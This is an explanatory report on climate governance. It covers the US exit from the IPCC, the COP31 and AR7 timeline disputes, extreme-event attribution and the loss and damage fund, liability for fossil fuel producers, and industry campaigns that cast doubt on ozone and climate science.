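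The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, so the US government has stopped taking part. In March 2025 it missed an IPCC session for the first time since the panel's creation in 1988. It nominated no authors for the next assessment, although 55 scientists at American institutions are working on it. The loss of US funding is serious because the country has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, according to Carbon Brief.

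The 2024 election reversed the US position on climate agreements faster than any IPCC report had moved it the other way. The United States is the largest historical emitter. No scientific finding between 2021 and 2025 had made human influence on the climate less certain.

### The Antalya summit and the next assessment

The latest climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. The United States sent no delegation, as in the previous year. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the main political text because it lacked clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blamed the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* and reported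 that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak provisions on finance.

Governments adopted many narrower decisions. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries also signed a pledge that electricity should meet 35% of the world's final energy demand by 2035. They found it easier to promise wider use of a technology that was getting cheaper than to agree to give up fossil fuels.

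Governments also disagree about when the IPCC should finish its next assessment. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three main reports finished by late 2028, when the second global stocktake ends. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. According to Basu (2026) in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, their reasons include scientific rigor, the burden of reviewing drafts and wider participation.

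At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a schedule, though they had narrowed the choice to four options. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out all four. Each would deliver the report on climate science, which covers the cause of warming, in April or May 2028, before the stocktake. Governments disagree about when to release the other two reports, on the effects of climate change and on ways to cut emissions, which would appear between July 2028 and July 2029. Those two reports contain the evidence that bears most directly on what governments stand to gain or lose.

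The countries resisting the faster schedule may have reasons other than wanting to keep inconvenient findings out of the stocktake. That motive fits Saudi Arabia and Russia, which export oil, better than it fits Kenya. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedule would give them unusually little time. The technical phase of the stocktake also ends in June 2028, before either disputed report would be ready under any option.

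On 4 December 2026, governments agreed on the IPCC's 2027 budget, without which its work might have stopped at the end of the month. They postponed talks on the schedule for the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7) until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned in April that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on a schedule before the end of 2026.

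## Extreme-event attribution and the loss and damage fund

The IPCC's main conclusions concern the whole planet over decades, but a government dealing with a flood wants to know how much worse global warming made that flood. Since 2004, scientists have been able to answer that kind of question for some heat waves, storms and droughts, using a method called event attribution. In 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage, the harm that emission cuts and adaptation did not prevent. Attribution studies helped the countries demanding the fund, but other influences on the agreement are easier to trace. Because contributions are voluntary, the fund gives large emitters almost no new reason to cut emissions, though legal liability could give them one if courts enforced it.

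### How event attribution works

Floods and heat waves happened before humans warmed the planet, so scientists ask how much the warming changed an event's probability or strength. They usually work in four steps:

1. They define the event by choosing a measurement, a region and a threshold, such as the highest five-day rainfall in a province.
2. They use weather records and climate models to estimate how often the weather crosses that threshold in today's climate.
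3. They estimate how often it would do so without human-caused warming, either by running models without the added greenhouse gases or by working backward from the trend in the records.
4. They divide the first probability by the second to get the risk ratio. They may also compare how intense an equally rare event would be in the two climates.

Suppose a river would have reached a certain level once in 100 years without warming, and now reaches it once in 25. Warming has raised the annual probability from 1% to 4%, a risk ratio of 4. People there should expect four such floods a century instead of one. The three extra floods are 75% of the total (1 − 1/4), a share scientists call the fraction of attributable risk. Over a 30-year mortgage, a homeowner's chance of at least one such flood rises from 26% to 71%.

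The 75% is the share of the flood's likelihood that is due to warming, not the share of its water. If the storm behind a 100-year flood used to bring 200 millimeters of rain and a storm that rare now brings 220, warming has made it only 10% more intense, even though 200-millimeter storms have become four times as common. A campaigner and an oil company could therefore accurately quote different figures from the same study.

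### The European heat wave of 2003

The heat in the summer of 2003 killed tens of thousands of people in Europe. Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) published the first formal study of this kind, *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, which examined the average summer temperature over a large part of the continent. They chose a threshold of 1.6 °C above the 1961–1990 average, which only the summer of 2003 had exceeded since records began in 1851. They then used a climate model to compare the risk of exceeding it with and without human influence.

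The researchers were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk, and their best estimate was a fourfold increase. Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a range of twofold to tenfold, which corresponds to an attributable fraction of 50% to 90%.

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) sets out the study's limits. An average over a whole summer and most of a continent is a poor guide to the hottest days in a particular city. The team also assumed that warming had raised the average temperature without making summers more variable. If summers had become more variable, the risk might have risen further. Slow natural changes in the Atlantic might also have contributed to the heat.

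Ten years later, *Dramatically increasing chance of extremely hot summers since the 2003 European heatwave* (2014) repeated the analysis with newer models for one of the worst-affected areas. It calculated that very hot summers, which occurred about twice a century in the early 2000s, should now occur about twice a decade. By its estimate, a summer as hot as 2003 had gone from once in thousands of years to about once in a hundred.

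Other scientists have extended the method from temperatures to deaths. According to the website Skeptical Science, one team attributed 506 of 735 heat deaths in Paris that summer (69%) to human influence on the climate, but only 64 of 315 (20%) in London during the same heat wave.

The possible use of such figures in court was obvious from the start. When the 2004 study appeared, Myles Allen, one of its authors, and the barrister Richard Lord published a commentary on its legal implications, according to *Human Activity to Blame For 2003 Heatwave* (2004).

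### Pakistan's floods of 2022

Rain is harder to attribute than heat, especially where it varies greatly from year to year. In the summer of 2022, monsoon floods in Pakistan affected 33 million people, killed nearly 1,500 and did about $30 billion in damage. World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists that analyzes extreme weather soon after it happens, released a study within weeks. *Climate change likely increased extreme monsoon rainfall, flooding highly vulnerable communities* covers the season's wettest 60 days in the Indus basin and its wettest five days in the two worst-hit provinces. The team published a fuller version the next year.

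| | 60 days, Indus basin | 5 days, Sindh and Balochistan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency in today's climate | About once in 100 years | About once in 100 years |
| Increase in intensity since preindustrial times, from weather records | About 50% | About 75% |
| Climate models realistic enough to use | 21 | 11 |
| Highest best estimates from those models | Up to 30% | Up to 50% |

Human-caused warming is only one possible cause of the rainfall increases in the weather records. Climate models could in principle isolate its effect, but many could not reproduce the region's rainfall, and most of the rest showed much smaller increases than the records did. In *Climate change increased extreme monsoon rainfall, flooding highly vulnerable communities in Pakistan*, Otto, Zachariah and Saeed (2023) therefore gave no overall figure for the effect of climate change. The "up to 50%" in the study's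 summary is the highest best estimate from any single model, not a combined estimate from all the models and records.

Weisheimer, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *CO2-induced climate change assessment for the extreme 2022 Pakistan rainfall*, took a seasonal forecasting system that had correctly predicted a very wet summer and ran it again with preindustrial carbon dioxide and cooler oceans. Average rainfall over Pakistan fell from 2.71 to 2.43 millimeters a day. They therefore attributed about 10% of the rainfall to rising carbon dioxide and the warmer ocean, without which the summer would still have been extremely wet.

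This finding is consistent with the earlier study, because a three-month average for a whole country can change much less than the worst five days in two provinces. But anyone seeking to charge emitters for the flood damage would have to choose which figure to use.

The rain was also only one cause of the damage. Otto and colleagues pointed to homes built on flood plains, an outdated river management system and widespread poverty. One way to estimate the cost of climate change's contribution is to multiply the cost of a disaster by its attributable fraction, so that a $10 billion flood with a fraction of 75% counts as $7.5 billion. *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change* applied this method worldwide, but presented its totals as a demonstration because reliable coverage of most damaging events was still years away. There was no agreed fraction for Pakistan,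 so the method could not be applied there.

### From Vanuatu's proposal to the Paris exclusion

The demand for money is older than event attribution. In 1991 the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, speaking for an alliance of small island states, proposed an insurance pool against rising seas, to which developed countries would have to contribute. Roberts, Zakieldeen and Niyitegeka (2023), in *Pocket Guide on Loss and Damage under the UNFCCC*, trace what happened to this idea and its successors:

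| Conference | What developing countries sought | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro, 1992 | Insurance pool with compulsory contributions | A mention of insurance in the climate convention |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Insurance, compensation and help with managing risk | Nothing on loss and damage |
| Warsaw, 2013 | Recognition that some harm is beyond adaptation | A body to share knowledge, coordinate and promote support |
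| Paris, 2015 | A separate place for loss and damage in the treaty | A separate article, with liability excluded |
| Glasgow, 2021 | A finance facility | Talks about funding |
| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | A dedicated fund | A fund, with its rules left for later |

In Paris, many developed countries wanted to keep loss and damage out of the treaty. They accepted an article on it in exchange for a sentence in the accompanying decision stating that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation. They conceded little, since the article did not oblige anyone to pay.

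### What changed between Glasgow and Sharm el-Sheikh

Developed countries refused a finance facility in Glasgow in November 2021 and accepted a fund a year later, so whatever persuaded them should have happened, or grown much stronger, in between. The general scientific case does not fit this timing well, because the IPCC had already concluded in August 2021 that human influence was affecting weather extremes in every region of the world.

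The floods in Pakistan and the study of them both preceded the 2022 conference, the study by about two months, so both could have influenced its outcome. The study gave scientific support to Pakistan's argument that the disaster was more than bad luck and bad planning. Without such support, donors could more easily have treated the floods as a matter for ordinary humanitarian aid. But ministers would have seen pictures of the flooding even without the study, and the study did not estimate how much of the rain was due to climate change.

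Developing countries were also unusually well placed to bargain. The G77 and China, a coalition of 134 such countries, had backed the proposal in Glasgow, and Pakistan chaired the group in 2022. Its members had disagreed for years about emission cuts, but they stayed united on the fund.

As the conference was due to end, the European Union gave way and offered to support a fund if the money went to the most vulnerable countries, if more countries than the traditional donors paid in, and if governments strengthened their promises to cut emissions. The United States dropped its opposition soon afterward. The Europeans got the first condition, left the second unsettled and largely failed to get the third. Their bargaining suggests that they saw the fund as a concession in exchange for a wider deal, not as a debt that science had shown they owed.

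The terms support this reading. A government that accepted responsibility for a measured share of the damage might have agreed to pay in proportion to its emissions, but developed countries insisted during the 2023 talks that all contributions were voluntary. Before the agreement they had preferred to adapt existing funds, and the 2022 decision still refers to "funding arrangements" as well as a fund. *An interdisciplinary approach to the Loss and Damage fund* (Yaguma, Chin-Yee and colleagues, 2026) attributes this wording to a divide between richer and poorer countries over whether to create a new body.

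### The fund's rules and money

Governments adopted the fund's basic rules on the first day of the Dubai conference in 2023. Developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change can receive money. When the board divides the money, it considers the scale of the harm, avoids concentrating support on a few countries and reserves a minimum share for the poorest countries and small island states. The World Bank hosts the fund for an interim period.

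Several governments pledged a total of $661.39 million to the loss and damage fund in Dubai. Some researchers had estimated that developing countries needed at least $400 billion a year, about 600 times as much. The United States, which had pledged $17.5 million, left the fund's board in March 2025.

The fund has been slow to pay. When its board was preparing to meet in Manila to consider initial funding for Caribbean and African countries, the fund had $250 million available and requests for up to $3 billion, according to Eco-Business' *Loss and damage fund faces US$2.8bn gap as first projects move ahead*. At its first extraordinary meeting, on 22 October 2026, the board earmarked money for a country for the first time, setting aside $20 million for Nepal after floods there in August, according to Jamaica Observer's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million aid for Nepal*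 (2026).

*FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a press release from Fill The Fund, a campaign for larger contributions, puts Nepal's needs at $4.71 billion. The grant would cover about 0.4% of that.

### Should attribution decide who gets paid?

If the fund is meant to address harm from climate change, its board needs a way to distinguish that harm from other harm. Governments have never formally defined loss and damage, and scientists disagree about how much event attribution can help.

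*Event attribution is not ready for a major role in loss and damage* (King, Grose and colleagues, 2023) argued that attribution should play only a limited part in spending decisions until the field advances. The most serious problem is that scientists need long weather records and models that work well for the region, and the countries most at risk often have neither. In 2023, floods and landslides killed at least 595 people in Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Scientists tried to work out the role of climate change but could not, because they had too few observations and the models performed poorly. A fund that required a risk ratio would have had to turn both countries away.

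Coumou, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *How can event attribution science underpin financial decisions on Loss and Damage?*, offered a way around this. They would separate two decisions that call for different evidence:

- To decide whether a disaster qualifies, the board would rely on general physics. Warmer air can hold about 7% more water per degree, for example, so scientists expect short bursts of heavy rain to intensify nearly everywhere, including in places without good records. A body such as the IPCC could list the qualifying types of event in advance, and the board could then act within days.
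- To decide how a country should spend the money, scientists would make detailed numerical studies of what caused the damage and what would prevent it next time. These could take months or years.

Under this plan, the fund could not refuse a country money solely because evidence was lacking, but it could refuse if evidence showed that climate change had played no part.

The proposal deals well with the data problem for heat waves and cloudbursts, but less well for events that depend on shifting winds and ocean temperatures. When Weisheimer and colleagues raised carbon dioxide in their model well above today's level, average summer rainfall over Pakistan fell by about 5%. The change was too small to be statistically significant, but simple physics would have predicted an increase.

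The plan would also make many disasters eligible. The Grantham Institute's *Loss and Damage Fund* (2023), a briefing by climate researchers at Imperial College London, warns that too high a standard would shut out the countries the fund is meant to help, while too low a standard could empty it before a major disaster. Requests total 12 times the available money, so the board has to choose among countries that all qualify. It cannot use physics to make that choice, and the existing rules leave it mostly to judgments about need.

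Numerical attribution might help the board divide the money more exactly, but the amounts would depend partly on where scientists had worked. Yaguma and colleagues cite a review of 113 extreme events from 2015 to 2020, which found that climate change had made 70% of them more frequent or intense and 26% less likely. Scientists chose to study these events and had the data to do so, so the percentages may not hold for disasters in general.

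### Tracing heat damage to fossil fuel producers

The fund avoids the question of who is to blame. Since 2025, researchers have been able to give numerical answers to it for individual companies. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin published an estimate in *Nature* that April, in four steps:

1. They added up the emissions from a company's operations and from customers burning its fuel.
2. They ran a simple climate model with and without those emissions to find how much the company had warmed the planet.
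3. They converted the global warming into changes in the hottest days of the year in each region.
4. They applied an estimate, from past economic data, of how much extreme heat slows growth.

"Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability", published in Nature in 2025, concluded that emissions linked to Chevron, the American oil company, had very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from heat between 1991 and 2020. It put the losses linked to 111 large producers together at about $28 trillion.

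That September, a team led by Yann Quilcaille of ETH Zurich published a study of 213 heat waves between 2000 and 2023. About a quarter would have been virtually impossible without climate change. The team traced roughly half of the increase in the heat waves' intensity to 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. Even the smallest producer's emissions were enough to make possible 16 heat waves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible.

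The calculations are most reliable in the middle step, which connects emissions to temperature. The last step is weaker, because economists disagree about how heat affects growth and whether the losses last. This is one reason the top of the range for Chevron is more than four times the bottom. The first step involves a choice that no measurement can settle. Callahan and Mankin assign emissions to the company that produced the fuel, but one could instead assign them to the drivers and power stations that burned it, or to the governments that licensed the drilling.

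A German case had already shown how hard it is to win compensation with such reasoning. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the energy company RWE for part of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, in proportion to the company's share of historical emissions. In May 2025 the court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for harm on another continent. But it dismissed his claim because it estimated that a flood had only about a 1% chance of reaching his house within 30 years.

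### The International Court of Justice and emitters' payoffs

Vanuatu, which had proposed the insurance pool in 1991, also led the campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the court what international law requires of states and what legal consequences they face if they cause significant harm to the climate. The court gave its unanimous answer on 23 July 2025.

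The judges found that states have a duty under treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, to take care not to cause significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to control emissions, for example by licensing or subsidizing fossil fuels without due care, may be breaking the law and may then owe compensation to the states it has injured. The judges also rejected the argument that the climate treaties had replaced the general rules on responsibility, so the exclusion negotiated in Paris protected developed countries less than they might have hoped.

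To win compensation, an injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the harm. The court divided this into two questions. The first is whether climate change contributed to an event, which science can help answer and event attribution was designed to address. The second is how far the damage is due to a particular state, which a court would have to decide case by case. A claimant would also need to prove that the emissions were unlawful, a legal question that climate models cannot settle.

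In the two-state example from the first section, each cut costs the state that makes it 10 and spares each state 6 in harm, so neither will cut alone. If a state were also liable for the harm to its neighbor, a cut would save it 12, so it would gain by cutting whatever the neighbor did. But if it expected to pay only with probability *p*, a cut would save it 6 + 6*p*, which is more than 10 only when *p* is above two-thirds.

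The probability is far lower for the largest emitters. The court's opinion is advisory and does not order anyone to pay. Attribution science makes harm easier to prove, but the court can hear a claim against a state only with that state's consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent.

Companies face a more realistic risk because national courts can seize their assets. Even a 1% chance of having to pay the lowest estimate for Chevron would be an expected cost of about $8 billion. An investor might take that seriously, but a company can respond by fighting the claims or lobbying for immunity. Governments similarly treated liability as a real danger in Paris and bargained for protection from it instead of making deeper cuts.

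There is little sign so far that the opinion has changed what any large emitter wants. Less than six months after the court issued it, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the climate convention. By the judges' reasoning, the United States would still have its duties under customary law, but an injured state could not sue it in the court without US consent.

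## Organized campaigns to cast doubt on ozone and climate evidence

Companies that make CFCs or sell fossil fuels lose money if governments act on evidence that their products do harm. Since the 1970s, some of them have tried to delay regulation by paying for organized campaigns to make the evidence seem less certain than researchers judge it to be.

Such a campaign can stop a government from acting without convincing it that the danger is imaginary. Suppose an emissions cut costs a country $10 billion and will prevent $12 billion in damage if the scientists are right. A government that fully trusts the scientists gains by making the cut. If a campaign lowers its confidence to 80%, the expected benefit falls to $9.6 billion (0.8 × $12 billion), which is less than the cost, and the government will refuse. It will also refuse if the campaign persuades officials that the cut will cost $13 billion,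 even if they never doubt the science.

The campaigns against ozone and climate evidence used similar methods. Companies and their allies demanded proof before action, overstated real uncertainties, attacked the people and organizations that assessed the evidence, paid sympathetic experts, and exaggerated the cost of regulation. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, traces the practice of disputing science to protect a product back to the lead industry in 1918.

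### The aerosol and CFC industries

After Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in 1974, American companies argued that an unproven theory did not justify government restrictions on a useful product. DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. But CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that waiting for measurable damage meant accepting decades of further damage. In February 1988, senators wrote to DuPont asking it to keep its promise.

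The industry also paid for a 1975 speaking tour of the United States by Richard Scorer, a British scientist who dismissed the theory. In 1977 the president of an aerosol company blamed criticism of its products on a disinformation campaign by the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, according to *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* (Gertrudix, Carbonell-Alcocer and colleagues, 2024).

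The CFC industry failed to prevent the American aerosol ban of 1978, but it had more success in the early 1980s, when scientists were less sure of the danger. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2% and 4%. In 1980, after the EPA proposed to limit the remaining uses of CFCs, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the limits. The EPA did not go ahead with them. The election of Ronald Reagan, who had promised less regulation, probably mattered at least as much as the lobbying.

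The Alliance, which represented about 500 companies, accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before the formal treaty talks began. Benedick credits the growing scientific consensus for this decision. The companies also had reason to fear that the United States would otherwise regulate them alone. When Reagan's cabinet divided over the treaty in 1987, American industry did not join the effort to weaken it.

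European producers had less need for a public campaign because they worked closely with their governments. Benedick told the Senate that company executives often served on official delegations. During the talks, his team came across an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. The letterhead is unusually direct evidence that a company helped write a negotiating position, but the Community might have taken the same position anyway, since its governments also had jobs and exports to protect.

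Benedick also claimed that Britain stopped paying for its Antarctic ozone research in 1985 for political reasons, and that American chemical manufacturers replaced the funding. He offered no document to prove the motive, and he repeated the mistaken story about NASA's software in the same testimony. If he was right about the funding, the manufacturers helped continue measurements that later became evidence against their own chemicals.

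### Ozone denial in the 1990s

Most large CFC producers stopped disputing the science after 1988, but some writers, think tanks and politicians continued. They claimed, for example, that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the stratosphere than CFCs do, but most volcanic chlorine dissolves in water and rains out before reaching the stratosphere. Satellites also found fluorine compounds building up there along with the chlorine. This was evidence that the chlorine came from CFCs, because the stratosphere has no comparable natural source of fluorine.

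In September 1995 a committee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on supposed flaws in ozone science. Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House, sponsored a bill to cancel the CFC phase-out. Three weeks after the hearing, Molina, Rowland and Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Congress did not pass the bill, and American companies stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses on schedule at the end of the year.

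Other opponents focused on cost. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated that the phase-out would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American refrigeration and air conditioning. The concern was reasonable, since UNEP's technology panel had also warned that scrapping equipment early could be expensive. But even the highest estimate is less than 3% of the benefits the EPA had calculated for the weaker 1987 treaty.

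### The Global Climate Coalition

The National Association of Manufacturers, an American business group, founded the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989 with 16 member organizations, and two years later it had 79. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and railroad industries accounted for about 45% of members on average, and oil and gas companies for about 15%. According to Brulle, industry was reacting to the climate scientist James Hansen's warnings in the summer of 1988, and it opposed a climate treaty because it wanted to avoid mandatory limits like those the Montreal Protocol on ozone had just imposed on chemical companies.

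The coalition used three arguments throughout: the science was uncertain, emissions limits would damage the economy, and developing countries had to accept limits too. In 1989 it published a study predicting that a 20% cut in emissions by 2000 would raise the cost of power by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Paul Bernstein, a main author of the coalition's cost studies, later admitted that they deliberately did not fully examine the cost of failing to act. In 1998 a trade journal, citing a study the coalition sponsored, put the cost of the Clinton administration's climate plan at up to $120 billion. The White House, which had an interest in a low figure, estimated $7 billion to $12 billion.

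In December 1995, the month the IPCC completed its second assessment, the coalition received an internal memo in which its own scientists rejected nearly all the arguments of the best-known climate skeptics. The coalition continued to tell the public that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts.

Another industry group planned a similar campaign after Kyoto. In April 1998 the New York Times reported on the group's draft plan. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, had convened the group. The plan defined victory partly as average citizens recognizing uncertainties in climate science. It proposed spending millions of dollars, partly to recruit and train scientists who had not previously taken part in the public debate. Industry representatives said nobody had yet approved the plan, so it is better evidence of what the group wanted than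 of what companies did.

### The charges against Benjamin Santer

In the spring of 1996 the coalition sent reporters a nine-page analysis accusing the IPCC of "scientific cleansing." The coalition alleged that Santer had rewritten chapter 8 without permission after the Madrid meeting and removed statements of uncertainty. The trade journal Energy Daily published the first article based on these charges, which Santer included in an email to his fellow authors, *Revisions to Chapter 8* (Santer, 1996). On 12 June Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had never seen a more "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process." Seitz had not attended the IPCC meetings and did not contact Santer before publishing.

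Santer had indeed changed the chapter. He had cut a statement that no study had yet "positively attributed" any of the observed change to human causes. The draft had also answered "We do not know" to the question of when scientists would be able to attribute climate change unambiguously, and he had replaced this answer with a longer passage. In *Reply to Energy Daily Article*, Santer, Wigley, Barnett and colleagues (1996) pointed out that the journal had stopped quoting the new passage before its statement that few scientists would claim "completely unambiguous attribution" had already occurred or was likely within a few years.

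Santer and his co-authors explained that governments and other reviewers had asked for changes. They had dropped the chapter's concluding summary because no other chapter had one, and moved about half of its contents elsewhere. The published chapter still devoted more than four and a half pages to uncertainties. Its main conclusion had barely changed, since the October draft already contained the judgment that the results "point towards a human influence on climate." The IPCC's leaders defended Santer in a separate letter, quoting the US government's request to modify the text after Madrid.

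The charge of fraud was false, but the critics had found a weakness in the IPCC's procedures. Edwards and Schneider concluded that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after governments had accepted it, and nobody had reviewed Santer's final version. Their admission is more convincing because Schneider had signed a letter defending Santer. Nature called the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but said the changes might have subtly favored the report's conclusions.

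None of the 96 governments represented in Madrid supported the complaint. The World Energy Council, which also represented energy companies, judged that the report had kept its scientific integrity. A month after Seitz's article, ministers in Geneva endorsed the report, and an IPCC official later called the coalition's effort "totally ineffective." But it took up most of the summer that Santer had expected to spend on research.

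### Exxon's forecasts and public statements

The oil company Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999, employed its own climate scientists. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared 16 projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners, and the other four came from other researchers.

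The company's projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, close to the 0.19 °C average of 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Ten of the company's 16 projections agreed with later measurements within the margin of error. Its scientists had also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the IPCC reported a discernible human influence on climate.

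In 1988 an internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. If the company had said that year that nobody had yet detected human-caused warming, the claim would have been consistent with what its scientists expected. ExxonMobil had less justification for saying in 2004 that scientific uncertainties still limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that the models were not good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. According to a 1982 Exxon projection, the difference would be 1.3 °C of warming.

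Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check their comparison against the documents. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were papers in the scientific literature, so the company did not keep all of this work secret. The study shows that the company's public statements contradicted its own research, but it does not show how many people believed those statements.

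### Telling a campaign from honest dissent

Industry funding does not by itself make research dishonest. American chemical manufacturers helped pay for the flights that showed CFCs were causing the ozone hole. Gertrudix and colleagues distinguish misinformation, which people repeat because they believe it, from disinformation, which is deliberate. They cite a finding that 130 of 141 books skeptical of environmental problems, published between 1972 and 2005, had links to conservative think tanks. These links are good evidence of organization, but they do not show that the writers were insincere.

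A better test is how people respond when someone answers their objection. The climatologist Patrick Michaels was among the critics who pointed out that models with carbon dioxide alone did not match the observed warming. Researchers added sulfate aerosols to the models, which improved the match. But in 1992, at a Global Climate Coalition press conference, Michaels and another skeptic had also argued that there was "essentially no scientific evidence for global warming." Since the same person can make a sound objection and take part in a campaign, officials have to judge each argument separately.

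The coalition failed this test when it kept using arguments that its own scientists had rejected. Brulle could not determine whether it also paid skeptical scientists for their work.

### Evidence of influence

Experiments show that misleading messages can affect what people believe. In 2017 a team led by the psychologist Sander van der Linden told American volunteers that 97% of climate scientists agreed humans were causing global warming. The volunteers' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 20 percentage points on average. When volunteers also saw a misleading petition in which thousands of supposed scientists disputed this, almost the entire gain disappeared. The team measured beliefs immediately afterward and did not measure effects on votes or laws.

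The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying had reduced a major American climate bill's chance of becoming law in 2009–10 by 13 percentage points. Their figure covers all corporate lobbying on the bill, most of which may have had nothing to do with the science.

The effect on treaties is harder to measure. The coalition spent $8.3 million between 1994 and 2001, and a related group launched a $13 million advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol. William O'Keefe, who ran the coalition, said the advertisements had been very successful in turning the public against the treaty. But the campaign began in September 1997, two months after the Senate voted for its conditions, so it cannot explain that vote. The coalition's earlier lobbying might help explain it, since its representatives met members of Congress every week and worked with the resolution's sponsors.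 However, the senators' conditions did not rest on doubts about the science.

The most direct evidence that the coalition influenced a treaty position comes from the White House. In talking points for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition, officials wrote that President Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you." They had reason to flatter their visitors, but they would have had less reason to write this if the coalition had played no part.

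Brulle relies partly on inference, noting that the US government never limited carbon emissions while the coalition existed. He acknowledges that other lobby groups, large companies and think tanks also opposed limits. In an earlier review of the research on all these groups, Brulle (2020) concluded that they had influenced public perceptions and political action.

Opponents of climate policy have since relied less on denying the science. *Understanding Delay on Climate Change* (2020), from the Institute at Brown for Environment & Society, describes research on testimony to legislatures in Rhode Island and neighboring states, where climate bills were stalling despite large Democratic majorities. Many arguments in the testimony had shifted from outright denial toward other reasons for inaction, such as size, timing, futility or job losses.

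### Why doubt delayed ozone action less

Doubt slowed the response to ozone depletion too. Thirteen years passed between the 1974 hypothesis and the Montreal Protocol, and for much of that time the largest European CFC producers helped keep their governments opposed to international controls. But once stronger evidence appeared, resistance collapsed much faster than resistance to climate action has.

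One reason is that few companies made CFCs. The United States had only five producers in the mid-1980s, so when DuPont, the largest, changed its mind, the whole industry's position changed. Far more companies depend on fossil fuels, as do governments that own oil fields. When BP left the Global Climate Coalition in 1996, dozens of members remained, and the coalition spent more the next year than in any other.

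CFC producers could also profit from selling substitutes, and many of their customers found ways to manage without CFCs. Four months after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. The telephone company AT&T helped develop a solvent from citrus fruit that could replace a CFC used to clean circuit boards. A coal company cannot switch to a substitute so easily, because much of its value lies in coal it has not yet mined.

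The main questions about ozone were also easier to settle. Scientists answered them within about seven months through the Antarctic flights and the Ozone Trends Panel. Climate scientists' confidence grew over decades, which gave opponents much longer to emphasize what remained uncertain.

Benedick adds that some environmental groups exaggerated the climate danger after the hot summer of 1988. During the ozone talks, he had told his delegation never to overstate the science, so that opponents could not use exaggerations against them. The climate exaggeration may have made campaigners' claims easier to attack, but companies had a financial reason to organize against limits regardless.

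### The US government's dispute over climate science, 2025–26

In 2025 the US government sponsored an alternative assessment of climate science. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, chose four scientists and an economist known for disagreeing with mainstream conclusions. They argued in a July report that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed. The EPA relied on the report when it proposed to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding. In that finding, the agency had concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles.

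More than 85 scientists published a detailed rebuttal. In September 2025 the National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute." The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026 anyway, and opponents sued within days, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal.

The EPA had changed its reasoning by then. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes at length a court motion that about 20 states, several cities and environmental groups filed in July. They complained that the EPA claimed in its final rule not to rely on the skeptics' report, and instead used a new analysis to argue that limiting vehicle emissions would be "futile." They added that a federal court had found that the skeptics' group violated transparency laws. That ruling concerned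 how the group worked, not whether its science was right.

An official could accept every IPCC conclusion and still argue that cutting one country's vehicle emissions would achieve too little to be worthwhile. In this respect the repeal resembles Bush's rejection of Kyoto in 2001, when scientists also answered the government's doubts without changing its decision.

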